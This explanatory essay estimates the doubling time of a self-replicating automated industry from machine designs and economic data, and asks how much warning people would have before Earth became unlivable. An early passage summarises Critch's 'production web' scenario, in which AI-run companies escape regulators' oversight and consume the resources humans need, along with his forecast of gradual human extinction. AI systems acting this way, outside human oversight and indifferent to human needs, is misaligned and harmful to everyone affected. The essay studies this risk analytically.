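# How fast self-replicating robotic industry could double, and how much warning people would have before Earth became unlivable

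## The question and the quantities it needs

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines, factories and power sources that together can make all their own parts. No single machine has to copy itself. For example, one plant smelts aluminium, another winds motors, and robots assemble more robots and build more plants. Nobody has built such an industry, because today's factories need human workers, which they can't produce. If AI and robots could do every production task (full automation), the supply of workers would no longer limit output, and the industry could use what it makes to build more of itself. Growth might then be fast and accelerating, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an "industrial explosion" in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they present as rough and tentative.

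Suppose such an industry expanded without regard for people. It would take up land, water and materials and give off heat, and at some size people could no longer live beside it. Would they have years or weeks between the day they first recognized the expansion as a threat and the day their surroundings became unlivable?

The question does not assume that the machines attack anyone. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a scenario without an attack in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities automate under competitive pressure until they trade mostly with one another and need nothing from outside. He calls this network the "production web". Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its own sector. People get cheap goods for a while, and regulators lose track of how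 the companies make them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

Critch later estimated dates for a process like this. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), he gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all of them together. He thought this outcome would most likely become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. His timescale is years, but it is a personal forecast rather than a calculation, and it includes deaths from war.

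Some engineering estimates give much shorter doubling times. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a series of posts that works out growth rates from production data and physics, finds that after decades of engineering advances, a solar power system designed only for fast reproduction could double in ten days to a month. An earlier post, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, assumes present-day production methods and finds a doubling time of about a year. The two results differ by a factor of between ten and thirty, which accounts for most of the disagreement over whether doubling would take years or weeks.

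### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount it gains in a short period is proportional to the amount already there. Ten factories that can build ten more in a year become twenty. The twenty then build twenty in the following year, with no change in how well any one of them works. In symbols,

size = starting size × e^(g × time),

where e is the constant 2.718 and g is the growth rate per year. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to become twice as large. Since e^0.693 equals 2, the size has doubled when g × time reaches 0.693, and so

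doubling time = 0.693 ÷ g.

*Part 1* gives a growth rate of 0.788 per year for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. Dividing the natural log of 2 (0.693) by that rate gives a doubling time of 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

At a continuous growth rate of 0.79 per year, the economy grows to 2.2 times its old size in twelve months, a gain of 120% rather than 79%, because new capacity starts producing further capacity within the year. Official statistics normally report the year-end percentage. Converting that percentage to a doubling time requires the continuous rate, g, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For growth of 3% a year, the multiple is 1.03, g is 0.0296 and the doubling time is a little over 23 years.

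### From doubling time to warning time

Warning time is the time between the first expansion that people would notice as a threat and conditions they cannot live in. If the doubling time stays constant, it follows from the number of doublings that separate the two sizes:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(size at the limit ÷ size when noticed).

The number of doublings needed to multiply a quantity by x is log₂(x). For example, log₂(8) is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A reader whose calculator has no log₂ function can multiply the base-ten logarithm by 3.32.

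If people notice the industry when it is a thousandth of the size that would make Earth unlivable, it is almost exactly ten doublings from that size. They have ten years of warning if it doubles every year, and twenty weeks if it doubles every two weeks.

The warning time is much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the sizes. It is proportional to the doubling time, so an estimate that is ten times too long makes the warning time ten times too long. The sizes enter only through a logarithm. A limit ten times higher than assumed adds 3.3 doublings, which in the toy case stretches ten years to a little over thirteen. Getting the doubling time right therefore matters most for telling whether people would have years or weeks of warning.

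Noticing late still leaves people less time to respond, because half of the growth happens in the last doubling before the limit. People who first take alarm when the industry reaches a hundredth of the limit have 6.6 doublings left, while those who take alarm at a tenth have 3.3. With annual doubling, the industry in the toy case stays below one percent of the limit for roughly its first three years and grows from half the limit to all of it in its last year.

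A constant doubling time is a simplification, and perhaps not a good one. Machines may get cheaper to make as industry makes more of them, which would shorten each doubling, while depleted ores or a shortage of sites would lengthen it. When the doubling time changes, the warning time is the sum of the individual doubling times. Forethought considers a case in which the growth rate itself doubles after every three doublings of the robot stock. If the industry in the toy example followed that pattern, starting with a doubling time of one year, its first three doublings would take three years in total, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and the tenth a month and a half. All ten would take a little under five and a half years instead of ten.

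### What is doubling

People who say that "the economy" or "the robots" could double in a year often mean different things. A robot count covers one kind of machine. Power capacity, measured in watts, covers generators of every kind. A count of factories leaves out the mines and power lines that supply them. Total physical output is everything industry makes in a year, including steel, cement, machines, electricity and chips. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services, including services such as haircuts and legal advice.

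One of these quantities can grow without a noticeable change in another. For example, in a hypothetical economy of size 100, an automated sector of size 0.1 could double every year while everything else stayed the same size.

| Year | Automated sector | Whole economy | Growth of the whole during that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 103.1 | 1.6% |
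| 8 | 25.6 | 125.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 202.3 | 34% |
| 12 | 409.6 | 509.5 | 67% |

In the fifth year the sector is 32 times its original size, but the whole economy is still growing more slowly than the real economy does in an ordinary year. The whole economy takes ten years to double for the first time, and about half of that increase comes in the tenth year.

Energy statistics already contain a mild version of this. According to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), solar energy grew by 30% worldwide in 2025, electricity demand by 3.0% and total energy supply by 1.7%. If those rates held, solar would double in 2.6 years, electricity demand in 23 and total energy supply in 41. All three figures are correct answers to how fast energy is growing.

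The stock of robots is smaller still. Forethought put the most recent doubling of the world's robots at six years, and said manufacturers had so far produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid ones. A tenfold increase would be 3.3 doublings and could happen quickly, but it would still leave fewer than a million humanoid robots, compared with a human workforce of several billion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, modelled the early years of a build-out. In his model, robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and total output takes several.

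For the long run, Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machines make everything, including more machines, goods become drastically cheaper and the prices used to calculate GDP lose their meaning. Ten times as many motors at a tenth of the price add nothing to GDP at current prices, but they still need ten times the copper. People living near the mine and the factory are affected by the amount of copper, whatever the motors sell for.

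Physical output is hard to measure as a single total because adding tons of cement to numbers of chips requires some system of weights. Energy use is a reasonable proxy. Nearly every industrial process needs energy, it has a single unit, and almost all of it ends up as heat in the surroundings, which directly affects whether people can live there. The proxy is imperfect because an industry that halved the energy needed to make each good could double its output without using more energy.

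### Energy, sunlight and land

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 for the first time, according to Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and 600 exajoules a year is an average of 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. This figure counts the energy in fuel before it is burned, and roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as heat during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (2026). The world generates somewhat more than 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.6 TW.

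Sunlight is the largest energy supply on Earth's surface and the natural baseline for judging added heat. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth's disc has an area of about 127.5 million square kilometres, so the planet intercepts about 174,000 TW, which Forethought rounds up to 200,000 TW. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect roughly 30% back to space, so Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW. Calculations of how much added heat the planet can bear should be based on the absorbed figure.

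Land covers about 149 million of Earth's 510 million square kilometres, or 29%. *Part 4* estimates that its fast-reproducing solar power system would produce about 6,000 TW if panels covered all of that land. That is an average of 40 watts of electricity per square metre over day and night.

| Quantity | Average power | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity generation | 3.6 TW | – |
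| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 0 |
| Solar panels on all land (*Part 4*) | 6,000 TW | 8.3 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 122,000 TW | 12.6 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 TW | 13.2 |

As the right-hand column shows, today's energy use would have to double fewer than nine times to match the output of solar panels covering all dry land. People would presumably be in trouble well before the last doubling.

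Both sizes in the warning-time formula must be in the same unit as the doubling time. Forethought estimates that 5% of incoming sunlight could run 10^14 humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses. Starting from 100,000 robots, that is a billionfold increase, or thirty doublings. But the power they would use, 10,000 TW, is only nine doublings above present energy use. At one year per doubling, the same end state is thirty years away if we count robots and nine if we count power. The counts disagree because robots are now a negligible part of industry. Their number could double many times before it made any difference to the total, and probably much faster than industry as a whole. Combining a doubling time for robots with a starting size based on world energy use would therefore give a meaningless warning time.

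### The four inputs

Estimating the warning time requires a long-run doubling time, which is how long a self-replicating industry takes to double once its mix of mines, factories and power plants suits its own growth. Engineers have tried to estimate it from designs for self-replicating machines, and economists from data on what existing industries use and produce.

Answering the question also requires knowing how long industry takes to reach that pace. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests all its own output and receives a steady investment from the rest of the economy. If the sector starts from nothing and the yearly investment is I, its capital after t years is (I ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1), where g is the growth rate. Doubling the investment doubles the capital at every date, so the sector reaches any large size about one doubling time sooner, but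 the long-run doubling time stays the same. Only the part of the delay during which people are already alarmed counts toward the warning time.

How large the industry is when it is noticed depends more on people than on physics. Solar power has been doubling in less than three years, and hardly anyone regards it as a danger to human life. An automated industry might cause alarm when its energy use reaches 1% of today's world total, or only when it reaches 100%, and it would double 6.6 times between those two points.

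How large industry can grow before Earth becomes unlivable depends on whether people first lose tolerable heat, farmland, water or air. Earth absorbs about twenty times as much power from the Sun as panels covering all land would produce. Growing from the lower level of power use to the higher would take a little over four doublings, which is a little over four years if industry doubles annually and about two months if it doubles every two weeks.

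## Estimating the doubling time from designs for self-replicating machines

Engineers estimate how fast a self-replicating system could double by listing its machines and working out how long they would take to make a second set. They divide the mass of the whole system by the mass of finished parts it makes per day:

replication time = mass of the system ÷ mass of finished parts per day.

Suppose a group of mines, furnaces, workshops and robots weighs 1,000 metric tons and makes 5 tons of finished machinery a day. It makes its own weight in 200 days. If the new machines stand idle until the second set is complete, the doubling time is 200 days. If each machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the system grows continuously by 1/200 of its mass per day and doubles in 0.693 × 200 days, or 139 days.

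Replication time depends on how quickly a plant can finish all the parts it needs in the right proportions. If the furnaces of a 1,000-ton plant can cast 5 tons a day but its workshops can wind enough motors for only 2 tons of machinery a day, the replication time is 500 days. Waiting for imports can lengthen it further. A plant that finishes its own share of the work in 200 days and then waits another 50 for computer chips doubles in 250 days.

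### Von Neumann's constructor

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself. His constructor moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows the instructions on a tape, picking out parts and joining them one by one until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape onto a blank one in the new machine and switches the new machine on. Because the constructor uses the tape twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers the common objection that a machine's description of itself would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

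The constructor resolves a logical question but has no particular speed, because its parts come ready-made. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the extreme case of a robot that would replicate in seconds by inserting a fuse to complete another robot. So a doubling time means little unless we also know what the machine starts with.

### NASA's lunar factory

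*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes one team's proposal to land a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Paving robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor, and mining robots would carry more soil to a chemical plant that separates it into useful elements. Other machines would cast and laser-cut parts from these materials, then assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts of power. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components per "working year", enough for one copy.

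The doubling time is one working year, or two calendar years in the study's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the two-week lunar night. The table also has a faster case, in which all existing machines cooperate on each new set and every set starts work immediately. Growth is then continuous, and the doubling time falls to 0.693 working years, or 1.4 calendar years. After twenty calendar years, output reaches 1.2 million tons a year in the faster case, compared with 51,200 tons a year under simple doubling.

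Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain in *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory* that the study team chose 100 tons and a one-year replication time as trial values, then checked whether machinery of about that mass could do the job. The team did not derive the one-year figure from the speed of any machine. The subsystem mass estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tons, so the 100-ton target was at least not absurd. The power estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so widely that we can't tell from the design whether the true doubling time would be one year or five.

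### Closure and the last few percent

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system makes without outside supply. The system may also get information from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of such designs, includes the option of having workers on Earth operate the lunar factory by remote control. The factory would then copy its own hardware but still depend on people, and it would need more of them with every doubling.

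Full closure over parts is hard because each machine added to make a part has parts of its own, which the factory must also make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* says the factory must make all its components and all the tools that make them. A lathe needs bearings, so the factory needs a bearing grinder, which needs grinding wheels, and so on. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list of parts stays finite only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part to make it. If the average is a half, 100 kinds of parts require 50 more, then 25 more, and the total approaches 200. If the average is nine-tenths, the total approaches 1,000, and if it is one or more, the list never ends.

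Materials pose a similar problem because some elements are rare in ordinary soil. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element it needs, under three assumptions about what the factory contains.

| Assumed composition | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
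| US industrial consumption in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

Of the three compositions, the simplest requires 4,500 tons of soil to make a 100-ton copy, and the most varied requires about 300,000 tons. In all three cases, a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by weight from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of material. Nearly all the digging and refining is for the last tenth, and the heavier equipment this requires lengthens the replication time. Freitas and Zachary therefore suggested that importing the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper.

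Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts". They are typically light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Even at a few percent of a system's weight, they can limit how fast the whole industry grows. In the hypothetical 1,000-ton system, suppose 2% of each copy, or 20 tons, must come from outside suppliers, who can deliver 200 tons a year, enough for ten copies. Each system can build 1.8 copies a year, so six systems already use up the whole supply. After that, the industry adds only ten systems a year regardless of its size, so its growth is no longer exponential. It takes one year to grow from 10 to 20 systems, two years from 20 to 40 and four from 40 to 80. If the suppliers' output also grows, say doubling every three years, the industry will eventually double every three years too.

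So we can infer little about speed from a claim of "98% closure" until we know how fast the supply of the other 2% can grow. One engineer in Freitas and Merkle's survey thought current robotics could support a lunar factory that copies 99% of itself by weight, but expected the remaining 1% to be a separate, difficult problem.

### A colony that lives on desert soil

In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt outlined a system for Earth that would import almost nothing. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a large array of solar cells and a colony of specialized machines, called auxons, that use dirt, air and sunlight to enlarge the array and build more machines. *Robot, Build Thyself*, by Thomas Bass, places the system on the desert flats of southern New Mexico, where suitcase-sized robots run between the panels on a grid of ceramic tracks and digger auxons scrape an inch of soil off the ground.

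Lackner and Wendt proposed extracting the ten most common elements in desert soil by heating it with carbon. The lunar factory's 18-element design uses the same remedy of restricting the machines to common elements. But Lackner and Wendt did not work out all the materials their system would need, so its closure remains a goal.

The dependence on energy is clearer in their design than in the others. The colony has no outside power supply, so it cannot double until its panels have delivered enough energy to build a second array and a second set of machines. Faster robots would not shorten the doubling time once the panels were the bottleneck.

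### Starting small and importing the chips

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), a paper by a NASA group, proposes starting industry on the Moon without landing a complete factory. The first shipment would weigh only 7.7 tons and could not copy itself. It would include excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers, a machine for making solar cells and three humanoid robots controlled from Earth. This equipment would build a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, and each later generation would be more capable than the one before.

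The first set uses about 64 kilowatts and prints 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so it would need about 1,900 hours of running time to print its own weight of 7,700 kilograms. At a lunar pole, where the Sun is up for longer, the machines might run 70% of the time and finish in almost four months. But the second generation is 2.5 times as heavy for the same function, because its alloys are weak, so making it would take more than nine months.

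Electronics make up about 5% of the first set's weight. Metzger and colleagues plan to import them at first and make 90% on the Moon by the third generation, 95% by the fourth, 99% by the fifth and all of them by the sixth. They insist on the last step because imports would otherwise have to keep doubling along with the industry. In their model, the lunar industry at full speed reaches 40,000 tons after a total of 41 tons landed from Earth. If electronics stayed at 5% of the industry's weight and all of them came from Earth, they alone would weigh about 2,000 tons.

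Once the industry is independent, Metzger and colleagues assume that it triples every year, a doubling time of seven and a half months. The result depends heavily on printing speed. They assumed that each printer makes half a kilogram an hour, while the commercial machines they knew of printed 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take up to ten years to build the next one. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the printers have to be copied too. With very many printers, the replication time approaches the time one printer takes to print its own weight. For a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70% of the time, the paper gives about three months, but these inputs yield almost six (300 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 4,286 hours). The group expected to get around the limit by printing moulds and casting most parts in them.

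Small changes in speed also compound over several generations. When Metzger and colleagues cut the share of time they assumed the machines would run from 70% to 40%, the industry ended up less than a tenth as large.

### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

A machine tool with half the length, width and height has an eighth of the mass. If its cutting edge moves at the same speed, it cuts a strip half as wide and half as deep, so it removes a quarter as much metal per minute. Making a copy of itself therefore takes half as long, so replication time is proportional to length as long as speeds stay the same.

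Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post by the engineer Carl Feynman on the forum LessWrong, uses this rule to get a doubling time of five weeks. His "Autofac" is a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a small two-armed robot and a miniature machine shop, under the control of AI software in a data center. Feynman started from the price of ordinary machine tools, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. He concluded that one machinist would need about a year to build another machine shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Shrinking the shop fivefold cuts the time to a fifth. Working around the clock cuts it to a quarter of that. He then doubled the result because a robot is clumsier than a person:

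1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year, or about five weeks.

Without the shrinking, the same calculation gives a doubling time of about 25 weeks. At five weeks per doubling, one Autofac becomes a thousand in a year and a billion in three years.

The estimate is probably too short. The price of a machine tool reflects the labor of specialized factories, which grind bearings by the thousand. A general-purpose shop would spend more hours making each bearing. Feynman concedes that he may have forgotten some highly productive machine, though he did include special tools for bearings, wire and motor windings.

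Some processes also scale down badly, and others run no faster in a smaller shop. Feynman says that electric motors get bulkier relative to the rest of the machine, and that heat-treating ovens do not scale properly. Steelmaking is worse, because a small pool of molten steel loses its heat too fast. He guesses that the smallest sensible batch is a cubic metre, enough for a hundred Autofacs, so one steel mill would have to serve thousands of them. Freitas and Zachary cite an estimate that puts the smallest acid-leaching plant that still scales normally at about a ton, twenty times the weight of a whole Autofac. Smaller robots would not speed up chemical reactions or the hardening of cement either.

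Even a modest share of work that does not speed up adds considerably to the total time. If 80% of the work goes five times faster and 20% does not speed up, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of the original, compared with 0.2 if all the work sped up. Feynman's figure would rise from five weeks to more than nine.

Supplying power would lengthen the doubling time even more. The Autofac draws 3 kilowatts continuously, or 60 watts per kilogram, compared with 17 for NASA's lunar factory and 8 for Metzger and colleagues' first set. Feynman's five-week estimate excludes the power supply because the first Autofacs would plug into the grid. Later ones would build windmills. If a windmill weighed 100 kilograms for every kilowatt it delivered on average, which would be light, each Autofac would have to make 300 kilograms of windmill as well as its own 50. If a kilogram of windmill took as long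 to make as a kilogram of machine tool, the doubling time would be 36 weeks. Windmill parts are simpler, so the added time should be less than this, but a self-powered Autofac would still take more than five weeks to double.

The Autofac also starts with very little closure over materials. It turns a 60-kilogram package of castings, electronics and other parts into a 50-kilogram copy plus waste. Feynman plans for the Autofacs to build a steel mill later, after which each copy would need only a one-kilogram "starter pack" from outside. A billion Autofacs would still need a million tons of starter packs, including all the electronics. One commenter objected that weight is the wrong measure, because most of the effort in manufacturing goes into those few parts. Feynman accepted that the parts are far more valuable per kilogram than steel, and his plan relies on making them cheaper.

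Other commenters questioned his simplifications. Industry uses plastic housings and carbide cutting tools because they save work, so replacing them with steel makes each copy take more work. Feynman would go back to hardened-steel tools, which a shop can soften, recut and harden again. He also argued that a simple machine that copies itself in weeks soon outproduces an efficient one that takes months. His arithmetic is right, provided that the simplifications do not themselves add months to the copying time.

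Another uncertainty is whether the shop could run without people. An engineer who commented on the post had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to change worn cutting tools once or twice a shift, spend half an hour or more getting the dimensions right again, and clear away tangled metal shavings. Better AI may take over much of this work. Feynman hopes that each problem a person solves for one Autofac will be solved for all of them, so that requests for help per machine fall faster than the number of machines rises, though he says he cannot prove it.

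The three designs that come with a doubling time get it in quite different ways.

| Design | Starting mass | Outside supply | Doubling time | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | None if closure is complete | 2 years, or 1.4 with cooperation | Trial value chosen in advance |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tons at first | Electronics until the sixth generation | About 7.5 months once independent | Assumed printing speed |
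| Feynman's Autofac | 50 kg | Steel, parts and electricity at first | 5 weeks | Machinist's labor, scaled down |

The design that imports the most has the shortest doubling time. The difference between five weeks and two years is partly a real effect of size and partly due to work that the rest of the economy does for the Autofac.

### What engineers have built by 2026

No machine or group of machines has yet made a working copy of itself from raw materials. Small mechanical devices that replicate in special surroundings have existed since the 1950s, but they start from prefabricated pieces, like von Neumann's constructor in its sea of parts. *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* calls this kind of replication trivial.

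RepRap, an open-source project for 3D printers that print many of their own parts, is the best-known practical attempt at a self-replicating machine. According to Hackaday's *machines that build other machines* (2016), a decade of work on it had not produced a machine that could truly build itself, and buying a printer was usually easier and cheaper than building one. A RepRap prints plastic brackets and gears, but its motors, circuit boards, metal rods and the plastic it prints with come from ordinary factories.

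Factories in which robots help make robots are older than RepRap. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese manufacturer Fujitsu Fanuc announced one in 1980, with a planned staff of 100 supervisors. Such a plant can automate most of its assembly and machining, but it buys its metal, chips and power. For mining, in 2008 and 2010 Metzger's group and its collaborators tested small plants that extract oxygen from soil like the Moon's, on Mauna Kea in Hawaii. Oxygen production is one of many steps in their plan.

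No full design has been built. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, proposes a 10-ton seed that grows to 100 tons, the size NASA's team chose in 1980, before it copies itself. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and nobody has settled the question since.

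## Estimating the doubling time from economic data

Industry already makes its own machine tools, power plants and cement, so we can estimate how fast it would double if robots and AI took over the workers' jobs without designing a new factory. We compare the value of industry's equipment and buildings with the value of what it makes in a year. This method uses records of working mines and factories instead of guesses about how many kilograms a 3D printer makes per hour. But it assumes today's production methods unless the economist changes them.

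### Payback time

The simplest estimate is the payback time, which is how long a piece of capital needs to produce enough output to replace itself:

payback time = value of the capital ÷ value it adds per year.

Value added is what a factory earns from its products minus what it pays for materials, parts and energy. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar use 2022 figures for US manufacturing from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so the payback time, which is capital divided by value added, is 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or 2.1 years. The note prints both totals in billions instead of trillions. This must be a slip, because US private industry owns about $27 trillion of equipment and structures, and manufacturing's share can't be only $5.4 billion. The slip doesn't affect the ratio. The note's summary table also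 prints its formulas upside down, but the correct calculation divides capital by value added.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens it a little. The calculation also leaves out human labor, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect robots to cost less than workers and think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the expense. They also guess that superhuman AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which would reduce 2.1 years to between about six months and one year. Their final estimate is "roughly 1 year or less", and nearly all of the reduction from two years comes from this last guess.

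The raw ratio also ignores compounding, which shortens the doubling time, and wear, which lengthens it. If new capital starts producing at once, the capital stock grows at 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48 per year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 9% of the stock also wears out each year, a plausible average for machines and buildings together, the growth rate falls to 0.39 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

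Davidson and Hadshar also calculated how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would work three times as many hours and, under AI direction, might get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Five months is too short because the price of a robot includes only a little of the cost of the factory that made it. Suppose the owners spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If robots and factories must both double in one year, that year's robots have to pay for a whole new factory, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. With a two-year doubling time, it is five times as high. The note says that a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months and could therefore afford this, but 24 ÷ 5 is only 4.8. The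 conclusion still holds. In the worst case, the entire $100,000 is factory cost, and the doubling time D, in years, satisfies

$240,000 × D = $100,000 × 10 ÷ D,

which gives D = 2.04. If factories account for only 30% of the price, D is about 1.3.

Hurried construction would cost more too, because builders now take a year or two to build a factory and would have to finish in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to two years. They then halve this, assuming that human mental work makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do it for almost nothing. The result is again about a year or less. They trust the robot calculation less than the one for factories, and their appendix ends with a looser estimate of a few years. As a check, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

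Binder calculates a much shorter payback time in his 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, or about $263,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Industry as a whole couldn't double that fast, because an hour of work is worth $30 only while workers are scarce and there are machines for them to use. After the first few hundred million robots, additional robots would have no free lathes or excavators to use and would add far less output. The doubling time would then depend on how fast industry could make more machines and buildings.

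### A two-sector economy solved by hand

Estimating the doubling time requires knowing what each kind of plant needs from the others, which input-output tables record. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years about what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assembles the answers into a table of what each industry uses from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and structures each industry holds.

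A toy economy with only steel mills and machine workshops shows how to get a growth rate from such tables. Suppose robots run both and cost nothing. A mill needs one machine for every ton of steel it makes per year. A workshop needs a quarter of a machine for every machine it makes per year, and it uses a ton of steel to make each one. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make one machine a year, this economy needs 1.25 machines, one in a mill and a quarter in a workshop. If it has 100 machines, it should put 80 in mills and 20 in workshops. The mills then make 80 tons of steel a year, and the workshops turn the steel into 80 machines. Ten of these replace worn-out machines, and the other 70 add to the total. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.70 per year and doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.70 years, which is almost exactly one year.

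An economy's growth rate depends on its mix of plants as well as on its machines. If the economy began with 50 machines in mills and 50 in workshops, the workshops could build 200 machines a year but would have steel for only 50. After replacing the ten that wear out, the economy would grow by only 40 machines. It could speed up by sending new machines to the mills until they held 80% of the total. The growth rate at that mix is called the maximum growth rate, or the Von Neumann growth rate, after the designer of the self-copying constructor, who worked out how to calculate it.

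For many sectors, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists each sector's yearly output. A contains the materials each sector uses up per unit of output, D the capital that wears out, and B the capital each sector must hold. In the equation, all output goes into other products, replacements or growth, leaving nothing for consumers. For the toy economy, the steel row means that steel output equals machine output. The machine row means that machine output equals (g + 0.1) × 1.25 × machine output, so g = 1 ÷ 1.25 − 0.1 = 0.70. With hundreds of sectors, a computer finds the largest g for which every sector's output is positive.

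The sectors that tie up the most capital largely determine the growth rate, however efficient the others are. In the toy economy, halving the number of machines the workshops need would raise the growth rate only from 0.70 to 0.79, while halving the number the mills need would raise it to 1.23.

### The maximum growth rate of the US economy

In *Part 1*, Binder solved this equation for 398 sectors of the US economy, using 2017 tables. He added highways, waterworks and public power plants to the capital that private industry owns, bringing the total to about $34 trillion. He then added two sectors to replace human labor. One makes robot bodies, each doing the work of about four full-time employees. The other runs data centers, where a $425,000 server does the mental work of about 130 people.

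The estimated doubling time depends on how many hours the plants run, because a machine that runs twice as long makes twice as much. Binder used surveys of US plant capacity to compare four cases.

| How plants run | Growth rate, free labor | Growth rate, robots and computing priced in | Growth rate, both ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
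| Staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

With the cost of robots and computing included, the doubling time is 1.2 years at current operating hours and 0.88 years with plants staffed around the clock. Binder thinks a fully automated economy would fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people but would still have to stop for both.

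Labor costs matter more than Binder suggests in his August 2026 article. He wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect the growth rate, but in his own table it lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years with plants staffed around the clock. Each additional multiple of the central cost adds about 0.07 years. If that pattern continued, robots and computing a hundred times as expensive would mean a doubling time of seven or eight years. Computing could plausibly be that expensive, at least at first, because Binder starts from a published estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range of that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay that predicts automation will greatly speed up growth, acknowledges that growth might not accelerate much if AI that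 could do most tasks was very expensive to build and improved slowly. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast, so high costs might delay faster growth only briefly.

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, construction 20% instead of 5%, and metals about 7% instead of less than 1%. This mix contains almost no consumer services, so Binder argues that the growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Today's economy has far too few machine factories to produce this mix, and the changeover would take several years.

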